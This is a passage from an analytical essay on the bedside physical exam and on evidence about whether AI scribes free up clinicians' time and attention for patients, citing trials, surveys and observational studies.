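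Still, the 63 percent figure indicates that most of these doctors failed because they never looked, not because they lacked the skill to interpret a difficult sign. Topol could reasonably reply that they were short of time. Verghese, who told the AMA that "every drop-down box is filled," also blames the templates in the medical record, which make it easy to document and bill for an exam that never took place.

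### Is it the exam that helps, or the doctor's manner?

Two guests in the autumn of 2019 spoke to this, though neither was there to talk about the exam. On Medicine and the Machine, Arthur Kleinman called for a return to caregiving and said he wanted doctors to be "able to participate" in it. The word "able" suggests that the obstacle is the system, not the doctors' character. Elsewhere he has blamed the pursuit of efficiency, technology that absorbs the clinician's attention, and too little time to listen and explain. Topol's remedy addresses the lack of time and part of the problem with technology. Kleinman's idea of care is also broader than Verghese's, because much caregiving involves no diagnosis.

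When Alia Crum told the hosts that removing warmth and competence "took away the entire benefit", she was probably referring to an experiment she published with Lauren Howe and Parker Goyer as *Harnessing the placebo effect* (2017). Jarrett (2017) describes the method in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent*. The 164 healthy participants thought they were in a study of food preferences that began with an allergy test. A female doctor gave them histamine, which makes the skin swell and redden within minutes, and then applied a cream with no active ingredient. She told some that the cream would reduce the reaction and others that it would increase it.

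She also varied how warm and competent she seemed. To seem warm, she introduced herself and asked the participant's name. To seem competent, she spoke fluently and made eye contact in a tidy office, and to seem incompetent she did the opposite in a messy one. Each participant saw her in one of the four combinations of high or low warmth and competence. The doctor traced the swelling several times, and an assistant who didn't know the participant's group measured the tracings.

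People who expected the cream to help had smaller reactions when the doctor was both warm and competent. The effect was weaker when she had only one of these qualities, and when she had neither, what she had said about the cream made no difference. The researchers found no evidence that her manner also strengthened the harmful expectation, though they had predicted it would.

So Crum's "entire benefit" was the benefit of a placebo, whereas antibiotics kill bacteria even when the doctor who prescribes them is rude. The participants were healthy, the effect lasted minutes, and each of the eight combinations of message and manner had only about twenty people. Even so, a measurable change in the skin is harder to dismiss than a satisfaction score.

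The result poses a problem for both hosts' arguments. Giving one's name takes a few seconds, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require the hours that Topol wants AI to free. Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019), in *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*, also cite research in which a doctor's warmth affected how long patients thought the visit had lasted. The experiment didn't compare an exam with no exam, so it supports Verghese only if a good exam is a way of showing warmth and competence. That is plausible but untested here. In a trial closer to ordinary care, which Howe and colleagues describe, patients with colds recovered faster after a visit with more empathy, explanation and eye contact than after a standard one. But the standard visit also limited touch and time, so one can't tell which of these differences mattered.

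### Wachter's objection

Robert Wachter, a friend of Verghese's and later a guest of both hosts, made the best case against him in the 2009 post, arguing that Verghese had "nailed the diagnosis but not the treatment". Wachter also wants doctors back in the patient's room, but he would put 20 percent of the emphasis on the exam and 80 percent on communication, such as taking a history, discussing a prognosis or apologising for a mistake. As a student in London, he watched lung specialists spend ten minutes examining a chest, and around the eighth minute he would wonder why they didn't just get an X-ray.

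He also saw a risk in Verghese's strategy. If doctors go to the bedside to test for fluid in the abdomen, and the tests are "terrible", they lose their reason for going. Talking and listening will remain a reason to go however good scanners become. He still held this view years later, when he told KFF Health News in *Patients Lose When Doctors Can't Do Good Physical Exams* that training in the exam may be worth less than training in communication or in analysing data, and that "you've got to make some choices."

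The best reply is in Verghese and McGee's figures, some of which cover the tests Wachter picked. They use likelihood ratios, which compare how often a finding occurs in people with a disease and in people without it. A finding with a ratio of 1 is useless, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more informative the finding. About 29 percent of patients with a swollen abdomen have free fluid in it. One of Wachter's two tests is for a fluid wave, a ripple that the doctor feels on one side of the abdomen after tapping the other. A fluid wave has a ratio of 5 and raises the probability of free fluid from 29 percent to about 67. His other test, shifting dullness, has a ratio of 2.3 when positive and raises it to about 48. If the patient has no swelling from fluid under the skin, which anyone can check, the probability falls from 29 percent to about 8.

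Wachter was therefore roughly right about one test and wrong about the other. Scans aren't perfectly reliable either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, doctors checking chest X-rays for an infiltrate, a shadow that can mean pneumonia, agree at between 0.38 and 0.58. For one bedside sign of heart failure, in which the doctor presses on the abdomen and watches the neck veins, agreement is 0.92. For judging whether the neck veins are raised, it is as low as 0.08. Verghese and McGee accept that some traditional techniques are too unreliable to keep, including tapping out the size of the liver. They defend a shorter exam of signs that work, which is a better answer to Wachter's complaint about how long the exam takes than the ritual argument is.

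It doesn't answer his point about humanism. Verghese and McGee base their claims about the ritual's effect on patients on placebo research and on studies in which lay people judged surgeons' skill from videos fairly well. Neither compares patients who were examined with patients whose doctor only sat down and listened. Until someone makes that comparison, Wachter's 80 percent is as defensible as Verghese's emphasis on touch. Patients also trust an exam because they think the doctor is learning something from it, so keeping the ritual after it has lost its diagnostic use would mislead them a little.

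### Did the hosts disagree?

Topol and Verghese differed mostly in emphasis. The July 2019 episode on the physical exam was a natural place for them to disagree, but the note from Medicine and the Machine calls the exam's integration with technology "inevitable" and "exciting" in the same sentence that mentions its ritual. Verghese could agree with all of that. He and McGee treat pocket ultrasound as the latest in a long line of bedside instruments, and they call percussion "the ultrasound of its day". A Viennese doctor began tapping chests in the eighteenth century because he remembered his father, an innkeeper, tapping wine casks to find out how full they were.

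The difference still matters in practice. McGee told KFF Health News about a resident who learned that a patient had a fever and scrolled frantically through the electronic record for the cause. It was an inflamed drip site, which the resident could have seen by walking down the hall. A resident like that needs the habit of examining patients more than a lighter workload, and Verghese's programme tries to teach that habit by drilling students in 25 exam skills. But in the same article Brendan Reilly, a former vice chairman of medicine at New York-Presbyterian Hospital, says that a busy intern spends an average of four minutes with a patient. Good habits won't achieve much in four minutes, so in such cases Topol is right to start with the shortage of time.

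Topol and Verghese come closest to conflict over diagnosing skin conditions. Topol told TIME in 2019 that a machine could diagnose a rash on its own, since doctors shouldn't be doing what machines will do better. Verghese and McGee put skin diseases first on their list of conditions that doctors diagnose by looking. They add that about a third of patients diagnosed with cellulitis, a skin infection, turn out to have something else when a dermatology clinic sees them first. Topol could take that as a reason to use the machine. Verghese could answer with a case from his survey, in which doctors had missed a large melanoma over a shoulder blade. Software that examines a photograph of a rash on the arm won't find that melanoma, and neither will a doctor who doesn't ask the patient to take off their shirt.

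## Has AI given doctors more time with patients?

AI saves many doctors roughly ten to twenty minutes per working day. It is much less certain that they spend this time with patients, and few researchers have properly checked whether patients feel better cared for. Almost all the evidence concerns AI scribes, which *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) ranks among the most quickly adopted AI tools in medicine.

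### Do AI scribes save time?

Doctors who volunteer for new software may differ from those who don't, so the best evidence comes from two randomised trials published in late 2025. In the first, UW Health in Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves, assigned at random, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe cut time spent in notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. It also seemed to reduce work outside clinic hours, but that saving was no longer statistically significant once the team removed outliers that its own calculations had produced.

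The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 percent to 35 percent during the Wisconsin trial. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not improve significantly, according to the summary in Consultant360.

The second trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), was larger and had weaker results. It assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the comparison group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which would have diluted any effect, and said that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

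Oddly, the DAX users reported a clear fall in work exhaustion, while the smaller fall among Nabla users just missed statistical significance. These were secondary results from surveys, and the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so the evidence is weak. Still, the results suggest that doctors may value not having to type and remember everything at least as much as saving time.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. It used records from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems to compare how working patterns changed over the same months for the 1,809 who had received a scribe and for those who hadn't. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation but only 13 minutes of total time in the electronic health record.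 The other three minutes or so probably went on different computer work, such as patients' messages and test results. Work outside clinic hours didn't change significantly.

Before they had scribes, these clinicians spent more than seven hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. The 13 minutes saved is about 3 percent of that, far short of Topol's "keyboard liberation". Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more time, including 27 minutes of documentation, but only about a third of those with access used it that much.

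The most encouraging figure on burnout comes from a study with a weaker design. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, analysed surveys of 263 clinicians in six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. Burnout fell from 51.9 percent to 38.8 percent. However, the study had no control group, and only 272 of the 451 people who enrolled completed both surveys. Clinicians who disliked the software may have been less likely to fill in the second one. The answers weren't anonymous, and at five of the six systems the software's vendor sent out the questionnaires.

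Rotenstein and colleagues had a much larger sample but didn't measure burnout, so their study can't settle the matter. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the time savings as low and concludes that AI could have no benefit for burnout in some settings.

Reports from autumn 2026 haven't changed the picture much. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) describes a study in which after-hours charting fell by up to 16.6 percent, which was the best result, not the typical one. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises another study, which found a modest time saving and longer notes. The next doctor has to read those notes, and may lose some of the time the first one saved.

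### Does the saved time go to patients?

By Olson's figures, the time saved would add little to each visit. The clinicians reported spending 0.9 hours less per week writing notes outside clinic hours, or 10.8 minutes per workday. Divided equally among the 20 visits that the paper takes as an average clinic day, that gives each patient about 32 seconds. Even the 20 minutes in the Wisconsin trial would give each of 20 patients only one minute.

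If the clinic used the time for extra visits instead, a doctor who saves 10.8 minutes a day could see about two more patients a week, assuming 20 patients in an eight-hour day, or 24 minutes each. But Olson's clinicians were saving time in the evenings, and many of them would presumably rather stop work earlier than use the time either way.

None of the studies described here tracks a doctor's whole day to measure how much of the saved time goes to patients. Rotenstein and colleagues list this among their limitations. They did count visits, and clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more per week than the comparison group's trend would predict. That gain is relative, since unadjusted visits fell in both groups but fell less among clinicians with scribes. At UCSF, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues found 0.80 more visits a week (*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*,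 2026). UCSF is also one of the five systems in the *JAMA* study, so the two results aren't independent.

Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, also looked at the length of appointments. They compared 125 scribe users at the University of Chicago with 478 similar clinicians. The users spent 1.8 minutes less on notes per appointment, but neither the length nor the number of appointments changed. The typical appointment in the data lasted 1.3 hours, which must include a good deal of waiting, so this measure could easily miss two more minutes of conversation with patients.

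The better method is to put an observer in the room. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had five trained observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital, with and without a scribe. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 4.5 with it. Average consultation length was 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it, a difference that could be chance. Doctors made eye contact for 69.6 percent of the time without the scribe and 77.1 percent with it. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.0 minutes of eye contact without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a gain of about 24 seconds.

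The effect was larger in a British evaluation. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers several kinds of care in the National Health Service (NHS), from general practice to an emergency department. Observers at five sites timed clinicians first without a scribe and then with one. The median share of the appointment spent on direct care rose from 70.0 percent to 86.5 percent, while appointments became 8 percent shorter. In a 20-minute appointment, direct care would rise from 14 minutes to almost 16, and the patient would still leave about a minute and a half earlier.

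This trial is the strongest support so far for the hosts' hope, though it wasn't randomised and the observers could see which visits used the software. Its figure for "direct care" combines talking, listening and examining, so it doesn't show whether doctors used the extra minutes to examine patients, which Verghese would want to know.

In both observed studies, patients got more of the doctor's attention without getting a longer visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 simulation of primary care, also reports no significant change in the visit's length, although documentation fell from 36.3 percent of the visit to 11.2 percent. Scribes may therefore give patients more of the doctor's attention even where they don't give them more time.

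### Who decides how the time is used?

In "Why Doctors Should Organize", his *New Yorker* essay of August 2019, Topol predicted that administrators would fill the time AI saved with more patients unless doctors acted together. His argument depends on who controls the schedule. A doctor who insists alone on longer visits looks slow next to colleagues, and the employer can refuse. If most of the doctors in a hospital insist, the employer has to negotiate because it can't run clinics without them. The October 2019 episode of Medicine and the Machine took up the same idea on a national scale.

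A group called Osler's Alliance followed. It doesn't seem to have become the force Topol had in mind, since he doesn't mention it in his 2026 essay and still presents solidarity among clinicians as a goal. He adds there that doctors would keep the longer in-person visits for important matters, while chatbots, video appointments and virtual coaches handle some of the rest. This is more realistic than asking for longer visits across the board, because he explains where the extra time would come from. Patients would also see their doctors less often.

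So far the American evidence doesn't quite fit his prediction. None of the five health systems in the *JAMA* study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and UCSF set no extra productivity targets, but visits still went up slightly. Some doctors may have chosen to fill gaps in their schedules, perhaps because their pay depends partly on volume. Organising against administrators wouldn't prevent that.

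The pressure could still grow, because scribes bring in little money by themselves. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate $167 a month in extra visit revenue per clinician, and Holmgren and colleagues estimate about $3,000 a year per physician. A hospital whose licences cost more than that has to cover the difference with other revenue or savings. UW Health did so by cutting back on remote human scribes. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say lowered costs by $4.4 million.

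In Britain, the explicit plan is to see more patients. Emergency staff in the Great Ormond Street evaluation each saved 47 minutes a shift, enough to see one more patient, and the department's capacity rose by 13.4 percent. The economic model built on these results assumes that clinicians will spend 80 percent of the saved time on additional patients. Applied to every emergency doctor in England, it projects 9,259 more attendances a day.

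Topol calls this use of the technology "destructive". That seems too strong for a health service with long waiting lists, where an extra appointment gives time with a doctor to somebody who would otherwise have had none. His objection is stronger where the extra visits mainly serve profit, or where visits are already so short that doctors miss things. Some trade-off between longer visits and shorter queues is unavoidable, and doctors bargaining for longer visits would be representing the patients they already have.

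Organised clinicians have affected the introduction of AI scribes in at least one recent case. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a 2025 pilot among advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those in the pilot averaged 6 minutes per note, compared with 14 for colleagues outside it. As the title implies, collective bargaining was an obstacle to introducing the software. Topol instead wants clinicians to accept the software and bargain over the time it saves.

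### Do patients feel better cared for?

Doctors think they are paying more attention to patients. In Olson's surveys, doctors' rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10, a much larger change than in burnout scores. But as Ekstrom points out, doctors and patients often disagree about how well a conversation went.

Patients' views are mostly positive, but researchers have collected very few of them. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients said the doctor had focused on them more, and none was uncomfortable with the technology. The Wisconsin team invited 856 patients to video interviews and interviewed 20, who described doctors as more present and explanations as clearer. The patients who agreed to be interviewed probably weren't typical. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review of six studies, found no significant difference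 in patient satisfaction.

Ekstrom examined six prominent evaluations of scribes and found that none had measured communication between doctor and patient with a validated tool, such as an existing 14-item questionnaire that patients complete after a visit. The omission matters because scribes could also make communication worse. Patients may hold back when they know a device is recording them, and doctors may offer less sympathy if they think of the conversation as material for a note. Nobody has shown that either happens, but a general satisfaction score might not detect these effects.

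A 2025 review of chatbots' empathy changed Topol's mind. *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals*, by Alastair Howcroft and colleagues, covered 15 studies that compared AI chatbots with human clinicians. By Topol's account, patients found the chatbots more empathetic in 13 of them.

The comparisons were between text messages, so they can't show that a chatbot is better than a doctor in the room. A doctor who is texting can't look at the patient, notice a tremor, wait through a silence or put a hand on a shoulder, which are most of what the two hosts mean by presence. The review does count against the stronger claim that patients can feel understood only by someone physically with them, since many evidently feel understood when they read well-chosen words on a screen.

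Some of the gap in the ratings could also reflect how little time doctors have to write, which would support Topol's original complaint. A chatbot can produce several considerate paragraphs in seconds, while a doctor answering messages between appointments, or at home in the evening, will tend to write two lines. A fairer test would give doctors as long as they wanted.
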